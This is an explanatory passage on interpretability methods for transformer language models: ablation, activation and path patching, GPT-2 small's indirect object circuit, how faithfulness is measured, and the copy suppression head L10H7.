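Where the question allows it, one can run several kinds of ablation and check that they give the same result. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) did this for off-by-one addition, where examples such as "1 + 1 = 3" lead a model to add one to every sum. Zero ablation, mean ablation and a version tailored to each prompt, when applied to the heads in question, all made the model always give the ordinary sum.

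### Activation patching

Activation patching copies a component's output from one run into another. It needs a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and a similar corrupted prompt that calls for a different answer.

Copying a head's clean output into the corrupted run tests whether that output is sufficient to restore the clean answer. Copying its corrupted output into the clean run, which amounts to resample ablation, tests whether the clean output is necessary for that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first method denoising and the second noising, and warn that the two are not symmetric.

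To see why, suppose two heads both signal that "Mary" is the repeated name. In one model, later layers need only one of the signals to avoid "Mary", and in another they need both. Patching a single head then gives these results:

| | Clean output into corrupted run | Corrupted output into clean run |
|---|---|---|
| One signal is enough | Restores the answer | Changes nothing |
| Both signals are needed | Changes nothing | Breaks the answer |

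Someone who only patched corrupted outputs into clean runs, one head at a time, would conclude that neither head matters in the first model. The same problem occurs in GPT-2 small, which has backup heads that take over when others stop working.

A sufficient head doesn't do the whole task by itself, because the corrupted run already supplies everything the two prompts share. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) illustrates patching with two sentences about Matthew and Robert that differ only in which of them "gave a ring to" the other. Both sentences repeat a name, so a head that signals only that some name occurs twice writes the same thing in both, and patching it has no effect. If the corrupted sentence contained three different names, the same head could be essential. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend trying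 a range of corrupted prompts.

### Path patching

When one patches a head's whole output, every later component receives the change, so the result mixes the head's direct effect with its indirect effects. Path patching separates them by picking a sender, usually one head, and one or more receivers. A receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual stream. Wang and colleagues' version works as follows:

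1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the corrupted prompt, and save all activations from both runs.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output replaced by its output from the corrupted run. Freeze all other heads at their clean outputs so that the change can't travel through them, but recompute the MLPs and the layer normalisation.
3. Record what reaches the receivers in this run.
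4. Run the clean prompt once more, changing only the receivers' input to the recorded values. Let everything after the receivers respond normally.
5. Measure how far the logit difference has moved from its value in the clean run, and average over many pairs of prompts (Wang and colleagues used more than 200).

If the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits.

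In the earlier toy model, one head reduces a later head's attention to "love" from 0.6 to 0.1, which lowers the logit of "love" by 1. Suppose the first head doesn't write its signal on the corrupted prompt. Patching the path from the first head to the logits changes nothing, because its output is at right angles to both word directions. Patching the path to the later head's query restores the attention weight to 0.6 and raises the logit of "love" by 1. Together, these results show that the first head suppresses "love" through the later head's query.

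Papers differ on whether to freeze or recompute the MLPs in step 2. Merullo and colleagues describe a general form of the method that freezes everything downstream, including the MLPs, except the receivers. But in their experiments they recompute the MLPs, as Wang and colleagues do. Freezing the MLPs brings a head's measured direct effect closer to its direct logit attribution, which also leaves out the MLPs' response.

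### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known use of path patching is Wang and colleagues' study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store ...". The names have swapped roles since the earlier example, so the right answer is "John". The corrupted sentences have three unrelated names. Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards, using the heads they found at each step as the receivers for the next.

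They first patched the path from each head at the last position to the logits. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 sharply reduced the logit difference between "John" and "Mary", so these heads normally promote "John". (Patching L10H7 or L11H10, the negative heads, increased it.)

Path patching shows that a head matters but not what it does, so Wang and colleagues also directly examined the three promoting heads, the Name Movers. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the right name, and the more they attended to a name, the more they wrote in its direction. To check that the heads copy names in general, the researchers took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP and passed it through each head's OV circuit and the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with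 less than 20% for an average head.

The Name Movers' queries seemed the most likely explanation for why these heads attend to "John" and not to "Mary". Their values seemed only to carry the name to copy, and the keys at "John" seemed unlikely to hold much information about the task, because "John" comes early in the sentence, before anything has repeated. Patching the paths from every head to the Name Movers' queries picked out L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10. When all four paths were patched at once, the Name Movers attended more to the first "Mary" and less to "John". These four heads are called the S-Inhibition Heads, where S stands for the subject, "Mary".

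Wang and colleagues then used ordinary activation patching to find out what these four heads write. They replaced the heads' outputs with those from altered sentences in which the repeated name, the position of its first appearance, or both pointed to the wrong answer. The logit difference was 3.55 before patching. It fell to 1.77 when only the name was misleading, to −0.99 when only the position was, and to −3.16 when both were. With both misleading, the model therefore favored "Mary" almost as strongly as it had favored "John" before patching.

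The S-Inhibition Heads attend mostly to the second "Mary", so the researchers next patched paths to the values they read there. This identified four heads, which detect the repetition in two ways. Two are Duplicate Token Heads, which attend from the second "Mary" to the first. The other two are induction heads, which attend from the second "Mary" to "went", the word after the first "Mary". Patching in these heads' outputs from sentences with a misleading position did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. Patching in outputs from sentences with a different name at the same position did less than 8% as much. These heads therefore pass on mainly the position where the repeated name first appeared.

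A last round traced the induction heads' keys at "went" to L2H2 and L4H11, which attend to the previous token. Patching the S-Inhibition Heads' keys added three more heads that detect the repetition less cleanly. The whole circuit looks like this:

| Group | Number of heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | "went" | First "Mary" | Marks "went" as following "Mary" |
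| Duplicate Token | 3 | Second "Mary" | First "Mary" | Signals the repetition and its position |
| Induction | 4 | Second "Mary" | "went" | Signals the same by another route |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Last position | Second "Mary" | Steers the Name Movers away from "Mary" |
| Name Mover | 3 | Last position | "John" | Promotes "John" |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Last position | Names | Suppresses "John" |
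| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Last position | Varies | Takes over if the Name Movers are gone |

These 26 heads make up 1.1% of all head and token-position pairs. The abstract on Wang and colleagues' conference page gives 28 heads instead. The circuit reveals little about the MLPs, which the researchers left running throughout. Removing any one MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together made the model unable to do the task.

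### Faithfulness and completeness

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it. The average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit achieved 87% of the full model's performance. This percentage measures the circuit's faithfulness, meaning how well it reproduces the model's behaviour without the other heads.

A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. If a model contains two copies of the same circuit and either is enough to produce the behaviour, one copy alone is perfectly faithful but leaves out half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues ran into a similar problem, because faithfulness alone would have favoured the less complete of their two circuits. The smaller circuit, which left out the negative heads and the backup heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the fuller circuit of 26 heads missed it by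 0.46.

They therefore added a completeness test, in which they removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked that the logit difference fell by about the same amount in both. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups, while the smaller circuit did not. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, the two results differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation. The model must therefore have ways of doing the task that the circuit doesn't capture.

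The circuit led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "John had a good day" before the last clause, and the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned "Mary" instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the extra length didn't cause the errors. They concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

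### Automated search

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers have automated the search. ACDC, an early method, starts at the output and works backwards, cutting each connection in turn and leaving it cut if the model's output distribution changes by less than a set threshold. This takes a separate run for each connection, so attribution patching instead estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the difference between a component's clean and corrupted activations by the gradient, the rate at which the logit difference changes with that activation. The estimate is accurate only if the effect is close to linear, so EAP-IG refines it by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs. These methods can disagree widely. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared EAP-IG with a related method, RelP, on six tasks and found a mean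 correlation of only 0.36 between the scores they gave the same components. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had only 23% of their combined components in common. An automatically found circuit is therefore better treated as a list of candidates for patching than as a finished explanation.

### Reuse in another task

If every task had its own circuit, understanding the one for indirect objects would explain little about the rest of the model. Merullo and colleagues tested whether tasks share circuits, using a second task called Colored Objects. The prompt contains one solved example, then a list of objects such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" and a question about the colour of one of them. GPT-2 small does poorly on this task, so they used the larger GPT-2 Medium. They first found the same kinds of heads for indirect objects there as Wang and colleagues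 had.

They then path-patched the new task and kept the top 2% of heads at each stage for both tasks. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. Duplicate token and induction heads again detected the repeated word, here the object in the question, and largely the same mover heads copied the answer. The main difference was in the middle of the circuit, where three "content gatherer" heads collected information from the question and steered the movers towards the right answer, in place of inhibition heads that steer them away from a wrong one. Blocking these heads' attention to the words of the question reduced accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, about the same as guessing among the three colours. Doing the same to three random heads from those layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

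The inhibition heads were also active in the Colored Objects task, but they spread their attention over both right and wrong colours and so gave no useful signal. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and one negative head to attend only to the wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%. The mover heads also attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the indirect object circuit. This shows that the mover heads respond to the inhibition heads in the same way on both tasks. It doesn't show that the model could have identified the wrong colours itself, because the researchers specified them.

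The 78% overlap is weaker evidence than this intervention, because two tasks can also share components that the model needs for almost anything. Li and Subramani removed the circuits they had found for each of six tasks, which included indirect objects, addition and science questions. For circuits found with EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. For those found with RelP, the difference was 5.4 points. But their circuits consisted largely of MLP blocks, which Merullo and colleagues did not count. Merullo and colleagues also point out that some circuits hardly overlap. The one GPT-2 small uses to compare years, for example, shares essentially no heads with the indirect object circuit.

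### How the ablation changes the score

The 87% figure applies to one way of testing the circuit. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways and got scores from below 0%, where the circuit gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one, to above 100%, where it favors the right name more strongly than the full model does.

Several choices affected the score. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating heads at every position also gave lower scores than leaving them intact where the circuit uses them. Cutting individual connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. Miller and colleagues think cutting connections at specific positions best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, but this version had a median score well above 100%. Even the number of reference sentences in the average and the order of the names in the prompt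 changed the score.

The order of the calculations also affected the score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3.5 and 0.4. Averaging the logit differences first gives 1.95 out of 2.05, or 95%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 87.5% and 400%, which average to 244%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which hides how much the circuit and the model differ on single prompts. Miller and colleagues found individual scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

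Some later work also subtracts a baseline. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines faithfulness as

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m is the average score on the task, and "nothing" means that the ablation covers every component. If GPT-2 small still had a logit difference of 1 with everything ablated, Wang and colleagues' result would count as (3.10 − 1) / (3.56 − 1), or 82%.

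The problem also occurs in models newer than GPT-2. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits in such models by replacing activations with ones from corrupted prompts, then tested some of them with mean ablation. On a task of completing documentation for Python functions, circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B dropped to zero accuracy, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 92%.

Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task, so researchers should say exactly which task they expect a circuit to perform and test it accordingly. For example, if the circuit is a set of connections, researchers should cut connections rather than whole heads. Miller and colleagues do not conclude that faithfulness scores are useless.

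*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) partly defends mean ablation, contrary to Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to prefer activation patching in most situations. In its early experiments, circuits reached good scores more easily with patching but were less satisfying as explanations, and mean ablation gave much more complete circuits. The paper also acknowledges that its circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in activations from any input the explanation treats as equivalent.

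### Where the model gets it wrong

GPT-2 small rarely prefers the wrong name, so a circuit can score well on average without reproducing any of the model's mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) generated 100,000 indirect object sentences, on which the model made 884 errors. They then compared the model's choices between the two names with those of Wang and colleagues' circuit.

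| Ablation | Faithfulness | Same choice when the model is right | Same choice when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resample | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |

Under mean ablation, then, the circuit gives the right answer on most of the sentences that the model gets wrong. Circuits from three automated methods did little better, reproducing 11% to 42% of the errors under mean ablation. The model's errors tend to have small margins, so a small disturbance can easily reverse them. This doesn't explain the whole gap, however, because the gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared the errors with correct answers that had equally small margins.

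They then searched for heads that would bring back the errors when returned to the circuit. Adding 63 head-position pairs raised the share of reproduced errors from 14% to 75% on a fresh set of sentences, while agreement on the correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions with the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors.

Most of the 137 errors this recovered came about through heads already in the circuit. When Zhang and colleagues path-patched the altered output of the S-Inhibition Heads into the original circuit's Name Mover queries, this alone produced the wrong name in 120 cases. The object in the sentence was part of the cause. When they replaced the information that the added heads took from a word such as "bone" with information from "snack", the model produced the right name again in 107 cases. In 68 of these, it did so only if the S-Inhibition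 Heads could respond to the change.

A smaller group of errors involved the Name Movers' keys, which Wang and colleagues had set aside. Heads in the first layer changed how the model represented the correct name, so the Name Movers attended to it less and the negative heads attended to it more. Patching only the keys at that name reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. The original reasoning about keys therefore holds for typical sentences but doesn't fully explain the model's errors.

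### Controls

Removing any group of heads does some damage, and patching in activations from a prompt with the right answer may just carry the answer across. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, shows how to test for both problems. Her prompts are three-token sequences of arbitrary words that follow one of two rules. In ABA the third word repeats the first, and in ABB it repeats the second. The model sees some complete sequences and then has to finish an incomplete one.

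An earlier study had found three groups of heads for this task. Abstraction heads turn words into variables, induction heads find the pattern in the variables, and retrieval heads fetch the word that fits. Wessel asked whether these heads already work when the model has seen too few examples to do well. She took their outputs from prompts with ten examples and patched them into prompts with one. For the ABA rule, accuracy changed as follows:

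| Patch | Gemma 2-2B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen 3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 59.5% | 27.0% |
| All three groups | 87.5% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| Equal number of random heads | 9.0% | 66.5% | 30.0% |
| Induction heads only | 70.5% | 83.0% | 82.5% |
| Induction heads only, donor with different words | 54.0% | 83.0% | 56.0% |

Wessel took the random heads from outside the circuit and patched them at the same positions. Patching them raised Llama's accuracy by 7 points, so some of its gain from patching the circuit's heads may not be specific to those heads.

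In the last row, the donor (the prompt that supplies the activations) follows the same rule as the target but shares no words with it, so the patch can't work by carrying over the answer. In Llama, the induction heads' outputs worked just as well with such a donor, which suggests that these outputs encode the rule itself. In Gemma and Qwen, such donors gave only 69% and 52% of the original gain, so part of what their induction heads pass on depends on the particular words.

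Wessel also patched the induction and retrieval heads into Gemma prompts that contained no examples and so didn't indicate the rule. Given the same two words, the model tended to repeat the first after a patch from an ABA donor and the second after a patch from an ABB donor. Accuracy on ABA rose from 1% to 56%, while patching random heads gave 0.5%.

One can check whether disturbance alone changes the answer by adding a random vector of the same length as the one being tested. Wessel summed the average outputs of 29 heads into a single vector for each rule and added a scaled-up copy to the residual stream of prompts without examples. Accuracy on ABA rose to 86%, compared with 0% for a random vector of equal length. When the retrieval heads were zeroed, accuracy with the rule's vector was only 13%, so the vector's effect depends on those later heads.

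Testing every head in a model also produces false positives. Gemma 2-2B has 208 heads, and if none of them mattered, a test with a 5% false positive rate would still flag about ten. To account for this, Wessel flipped the sign of each prompt pair's results at random 5,000 times and recorded the highest average score of any head each time. A head counts as significant only if its average score exceeds 95% of these maximums.

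Li and Subramani's random control sets contain as many heads and as many MLPs as the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and every circuit beat all of its random sets. But this test is weak, because a set of components that the model needs for every task would also pass it. To show that a circuit is specific to one task, one also has to compare it with the circuits of other tasks, as Li and Subramani did.

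In GPT-2, each head has its own queries, keys and values, but in many later models several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. This is called grouped-query attention, and it makes individual heads harder to test. Llama 3.1-8B, for example, has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values. Patching a shared key or value affects all four query heads that use it, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of any one head. Wessel avoided this by patching each query head's own result, after the head combines the values but before the output matrix is applied. TransformerLens, the software she used, also makes a separate copy of the shared key and value weights for each query head, so researchers can patch those inputs one head at a time.

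## Why do some heads push down the token the model is about to repeat?

Two late heads in GPT-2 small, L10H7 and L11H10, lower the logit of the correct name in Wang and colleagues' sentences about Mary and John. Olsson and colleagues similarly found that, on repeated random tokens, a few heads attend to the same token as an induction head would but lower its logit. Training rewards a model for giving the correct token a high probability, so it seems odd that training would produce heads that lower that token's logit.

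McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, explain both findings with one mechanism. They define negative heads as heads that mainly reduce the model's confidence in particular tokens, and studied one of them, L10H7, on OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training text. They conclude that this head mostly reduces confidence in tokens the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text, whether or not repeating them would be right. This improves the model's predictions on average. But in the sentences about Mary and John, the right answer is always a name that has already appeared, so the head reduces the model's confidence in it.

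### The three steps

McDougall and colleagues call the mechanism copy suppression. In "All's fair in love and", it works like this:

1. **Prior copying.** Earlier layers predict "love", a word that is already in the text.
2. **Attention.** At "and", L10H7 picks up this prediction from the residual stream and attends back to "love".
3. **Suppression.** The head writes against the direction of "love", which lowers its logit and leaves more probability for "war".

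The same thing happens on ordinary web text. After "tourist area in Beijing. A university in", for example, the head makes "Beijing" less likely, and the text continues with "Northeastern".

To see how typical such cases are, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions on which L10H7 had the greatest effect. That 5% accounted for half of the head's total benefit to the model. They counted a case as copy suppression if a token from the context was among the ten most likely predictions at the head's input (according to the logit lens), was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. All three conditions held in 80% of the sampled cases. The sample doesn't show what the head does on the other 95% of predictions.

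Most of L10H7's effect on GPT-2 small's loss is direct. The loss, which training minimises, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token, and it averages about 3 on this text. Ablating the head's direct path to the logits raised the loss by 0.0102, while ablating all its indirect paths raised it by 0.0016.

### Evidence from the weights

Running a head on sample text shows only what it does on that text, so McDougall and colleagues also used the weights to work out what L10H7 would do for every token in the vocabulary.

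The researchers needed a vector to represent each token as the head reads it. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and to score them at the end, but its later layers seem to identify a token mainly from the first MLP's output. Deleting the original token vector from the stream after the first MLP slightly lowered the average loss, from 3.047 to 3.044. They therefore used the first MLP's output for the token on its own, which they call the effective embedding.

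For the OV circuit, they multiplied three matrices:

W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E)

Here W_E holds the original token vectors, MLP₀ turns them into effective embeddings, W_OV is the head's OV matrix and W_U is the unembedding. The resulting matrix has a row and a column for each of about 50,000 tokens. The column for "love" lists how much the head would add to every token's logit if it attended only to "love". Its diagonal entry is the effect on the logit of "love" itself.

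For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column, compared with about 0.02% expected by chance. For 98.86%, it was in the most negative 5%. The head behaved similarly on real text. When it placed more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78.24% of cases.

Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "the" and "their". The head also suppresses variants of the word it attends to. In 42% of cases on real text, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but wasn't the most suppressed. In nine out of ten of these cases, the most suppressed token was a variant of it, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". The similarity of the two words' vectors explains only part of this, so McDougall and colleagues suggest that the head suppresses all of a word's variants.

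For the QK circuit, the question is whether a prediction of "love" makes the head attend to "love". A model that predicts a token has that token's unembedding direction in its residual stream, so the researchers used this direction as the query and effective embeddings as the keys:

W_U W_QK MLP₀(W_E)

For 95.72% of tokens, the predicted token got a higher attention score than any other token in the vocabulary.

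McDougall and colleagues showed that L10H7 responds to the predicted token rather than the current one. They had to test this because GPT-2 small uses one matrix for both input and output, so the direction for predicting "love" is also the vector for reading it. The head might therefore attend to tokens similar to the current one, regardless of what the model predicts. If so, it should match tokens at least as well when the query represents the current token. But when they used effective embeddings for both queries and keys, the matches became much worse. L3H0, a duplicate token head, showed the reverse pattern, as expected of a head that attends to earlier copies of the current token.

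An intervention on the sentences about Mary and John supports the same conclusion. L10H7 normally attends more to the right name than to the repeated one. When the researchers replaced the Name Movers' input to L10H7 with their outputs from sentences with three unrelated names, this gap in attention shrank to 0.08. For L11H10, it almost vanished. So the negative heads attend to the right name because the Name Movers have already predicted it, which is also why these two heads account for 39% of the model's self-repair when the Name Movers are removed.

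### How much of L10H7 is copy suppression?

A head could pass all these tests and still do other things. McDougall and colleagues therefore designed an ablation that removes everything L10H7 does except copy suppression. It has two parts:

- **OV part.** From each token the head attends to, keep only the part of the output that lies along that token's own unembedding direction, and only if it is negative.
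- **QK part.** Keep the head's output only from the 5% of context tokens that the model most strongly predicts at the current position, and replace the rest with averages. In a context of 200 tokens, this leaves ten.

In the proverb, what remains is the part of the output from "love" that lowers "love".

They then measured how far the ablation moved the model's predictions, using the KL divergence from the original predictions and averaging over OpenWebText. For comparison, they did the same after mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect:

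effect explained = 1 − D(copy suppression kept) / D(whole head ablated)

Copy suppression explained 76.9% of L10H7's effect on the model's predictions. By this measure, if removing the whole head shifted the predictions by 0.10 on average and keeping only copy suppression shifted them by 0.02, copy suppression would explain 80% of the effect. Restricting only the OV circuit gave 81.1%, and restricting only the QK circuit gave 95.2%, so most of the unexplained effect comes from what the head writes rather than which tokens it reads. On the 1% of predictions where removing the head mattered most, copy suppression explained 88.1%.

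The 76.9% needs a baseline, because heads that don't suppress anything should score low. L10H7 scored highest of all the heads in the last three layers, but many others scored above 50%. The measure therefore distinguishes L10H7 from ordinary heads less sharply than it would seem from that score alone.

The result also depends on the metric. When McDougall and colleagues used the average change in loss instead of KL divergence, copy suppression explained 82% of the effect. But errors in opposite directions cancel in this average. If the restricted head makes the loss 0.3 too high on one token and 0.3 too low on another, the average change is zero. When they ignored the sign of each change, the figure fell to 45%.

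They also found that L10H7 makes the prediction worse almost as often as it makes it better. Most heads in the last three layers have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens, so this is not very unusual. L10H7 helps on average, but it can easily look like a defect in a task where repetition is always right.

The least understood part is the query. In the preprint of *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) report a stricter ablation in which the attention to each context token depends only on how strongly the residual stream points in that token's unembedding direction. This explained 25% of the head's effect. The figure rose to 61% when they included variants of each word and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. In 39 of the 57 worst remaining failures, the head had attended most to a capitalised word. This suggests that their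 method missed cases of copy suppression, not that the head was doing something else.

The head's attention also depends on a part of the query perpendicular to the predicted token's direction, and McDougall and colleagues don't know what this part represents. In the sentences about Mary and John, it comes from the Name Movers and matters slightly more than the part along the name's direction. Restricting the key to the effective embedding also lowers attention, typically by 0.09, compared with an average attention of 0.21. So the calculation from the weights describes an idealised version of the head. McDougall and colleagues say their account doesn't predict exactly when copy suppression will act in a given text, or how strongly.

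### Effects on confidence

Most heads concentrate probability on fewer tokens, which lowers the entropy of the prediction. McDougall and colleagues measured each head's effect by subtracting its output from the final logits and recalculating the entropy. L10H7 raised entropy the most, and L11H10 and L8H10 also raised it noticeably.

Higher entropy is useful only if the model is too confident to begin with. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the tokens to which it gives a probability of 70% turn out to be right 70% of the time. The researchers used a score that is 0 for perfect calibration and 1 for a model that is always completely certain. By this measure, L10H7 reduced overconfidence while most other heads increased it. (They also write that removing L10H7 makes the model underconfident, which is hard to reconcile with this, since removing a head that reduces overconfidence should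 increase it.)

L10H7 makes the model less certain by lowering the logits of particular tokens, while the entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues found do so by shrinking all the logits together.

### Why do such heads form?

A head's role in a finished model may not be the reason it formed. McDougall and colleagues offer three theories of how negative heads arise and call all three speculative.

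One theory is that these heads form to curb overconfidence. Raising the probability of a token from 99% to 99.99% lowers the loss by only 0.01 if the token is right. If it is wrong, the other tokens' probabilities shrink by a factor of 100 and the loss rises by 4.6. The extra confidence lowers the average loss only if the model is wrong less than about once in 460 such predictions, so a head that restrains it could be useful. The calibration results fit this theory, but any head that lowers the probability of likely tokens would make the model less confident, regardless of why it formed.

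A second theory is that negative heads form to correct naive copying. Once a word such as "Beijing" has appeared, it is more likely to appear again. Early heads might learn a crude version of this rule and predict repeats too readily, and later heads would then correct their predictions. This would also explain why L10H7 doesn't suppress function words, because one appearance of "of" hardly makes another more likely. But the other two theories can also explain this. Function words have shorter unembedding vectors in GPT-2 small, so the model may be less confident about them in the first place.

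The third theory is that negative heads may correct for a side effect of using the same matrix for input and output. A token's vector has a large dot product with itself, so if it passes through the layers unchanged, the model will tend to predict the current token again. The strongest negative heads that McDougall and colleagues found are in GPT-2 small and Stanford's versions of GPT-2, which all use one matrix for both purposes. But the Pythia models use separate matrices and also have negative heads, so this can't be the whole explanation.

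McDougall and colleagues suggested testing the second theory by checking whether negative heads appear during training at the same time as copying. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) reports a similar test on Pythia models of 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, again using sentences with one repeated name. Early in training, these models temporarily prefer the repeated, wrong name. At step 2,000 of 143,000, the smallest model chose the right name only 31.7% of the time, worse than guessing, although its loss on ordinary text was steadily falling.

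Dahiya and Blondin selected heads that seemed to cause this and replaced their outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name. In the smallest model, the replacement raised the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 0.80. To check that the heads were copying, Dahiya and Blondin also changed the name that the heads read at the first mention, and the heads promoted the new name instead.

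They then looked for the head that does most to lower the wrong name in the finished model and traced it back through training.

| | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the repeated name, worst point | 0.009 | 0.062 | 0.014 |
| Attention to the repeated name, end of training | 0.934 | 0.336 | 0.527 |
| Direct effect on that name's logit, worst point | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
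| Direct effect on that name's logit, end of training | −6.22 | −2.10 | −7.27 |

When the models performed worst, the copying heads were already active and the suppressing head did almost nothing. In the 160M model, the suppressing head's attention to the repeated name jumped to 0.849 within the next 1,000 steps, as the model began to recover. Giving the early models the fully trained head's weights, and changing nothing else, closed 35% to 68% of the gap to the final logit difference. Dahiya and Blondin found a similar order in two GPT-2 models trained at Stanford. At step 1,500, replacing the later suppressing head's output changed almost nothing, but at the end of training the same replacement reduced the logit difference by 1.9 in one model and 1.5 in the other.

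The second theory predicts this order, but the order doesn't prove that copying causes suppression to develop. Dahiya and Blondin point out that the training data might produce the same order, and that distinguishing the two explanations would require changing the data or intervening during training. Their suppressing heads also differ from L10H7 in that they lower the repeated name, which is wrong, while L10H7 lowers the right one because the model predicts it.

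The second theory fits a much simpler model less well. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes small transformers in which one head copies tokens and another suppresses them. The two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head can't receive the copying head's output or respond to its mistakes. It seems only to adjust the total slightly. Something that looks like copy suppression can therefore develop without an earlier prediction to correct, at least in a model that only sorts lists.

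### Anti-induction and other models

McDougall and colleagues use the term "anti-induction heads" for the suppressing heads that Olsson and colleagues found on random tokens. When an induction head predicts "sat" after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a copy suppression head in a later layer would attend back to "sat" and lower its logit. The later head would seem to detect repeated phrases itself, although it is the induction head that detects them.

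If this is right, the same heads should suppress names in the indirect object task and repeated tokens in random sequences. McDougall and colleagues measured how much heads from several model families directly lowered the correct token's logit on each task. Among heads that lowered it on both, the two effects were strongly correlated, and L10H7 had the largest effects of all. Random sequences contain no sentences about people, so the suppression can't depend on anything specific to the indirect object task.

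*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) applies this point to an earlier suggestion that certain heads help a model state facts by suppressing false statements copied from the prompt. If heads like L10H7 suppress copying in general, they should suppress true statements from the prompt just as they do false ones.

There is less evidence from other models. McDougall and colleagues repeated the QK test on every head in GPT-2 Medium, and the two heads that stood out most were among the three that most strongly suppressed the correct name in the indirect object task. They also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models. None of these models was trained to isolate a cause. But Pythia was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, so negative heads can't be merely a response to dropout.

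In Llama-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, McDougall and colleagues found heads that suppress copying on ordinary text, but these heads had much weaker direct effects than those in the smaller models. The researchers suggest that models with more heads spread the suppression across more of them. On the indirect object task, the Llama-2 heads didn't divide into promoting and suppressing groups. The researchers didn't work out the mechanism in any of these larger models in as much detail as they had for L10H7.

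The closest test in a more recent model comes from *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), which examines how Google's Gemma 3 12B moves away from its original answer when a prompt is negated. Restoring the outputs of five heads at the last position to their values without the negation undid 21.4% of the shift between the original answer and the alternative, compared with 2.1% for random heads from the same layers. In the 4B version of the model, five separately chosen heads undid 29.5%, but random heads undid 12.0%, so the effect was less specific to the chosen heads.

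For one of the heads, L31H13, the experimenters restored only what the head read from the answer's tokens in the prompt. This raised the original answer's probability by about 14% of its value and slightly lowered the alternative's. L31H13 therefore lowers the probability of an answer that appears in the text, as L10H7 does. But it does so in response to negation, and the experiment doesn't test whether it responds to an earlier layer's prediction, the defining feature of copy suppression.

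### One job or several?

L10H7 seems unusual in having one main job. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as "this sentence is a question". For each head, the researchers looked at the ten features it contributed to most. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so the researchers estimate that about 90% of heads do at least two different jobs.

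The autoencoder features for L10H2 suggested that it copies digits from earlier in a text and also helps to complete web addresses. To check this without the autoencoders, the researchers wrote a set of prompts for each task and ablated each head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating L10H2 hurt performance the most on both sets.

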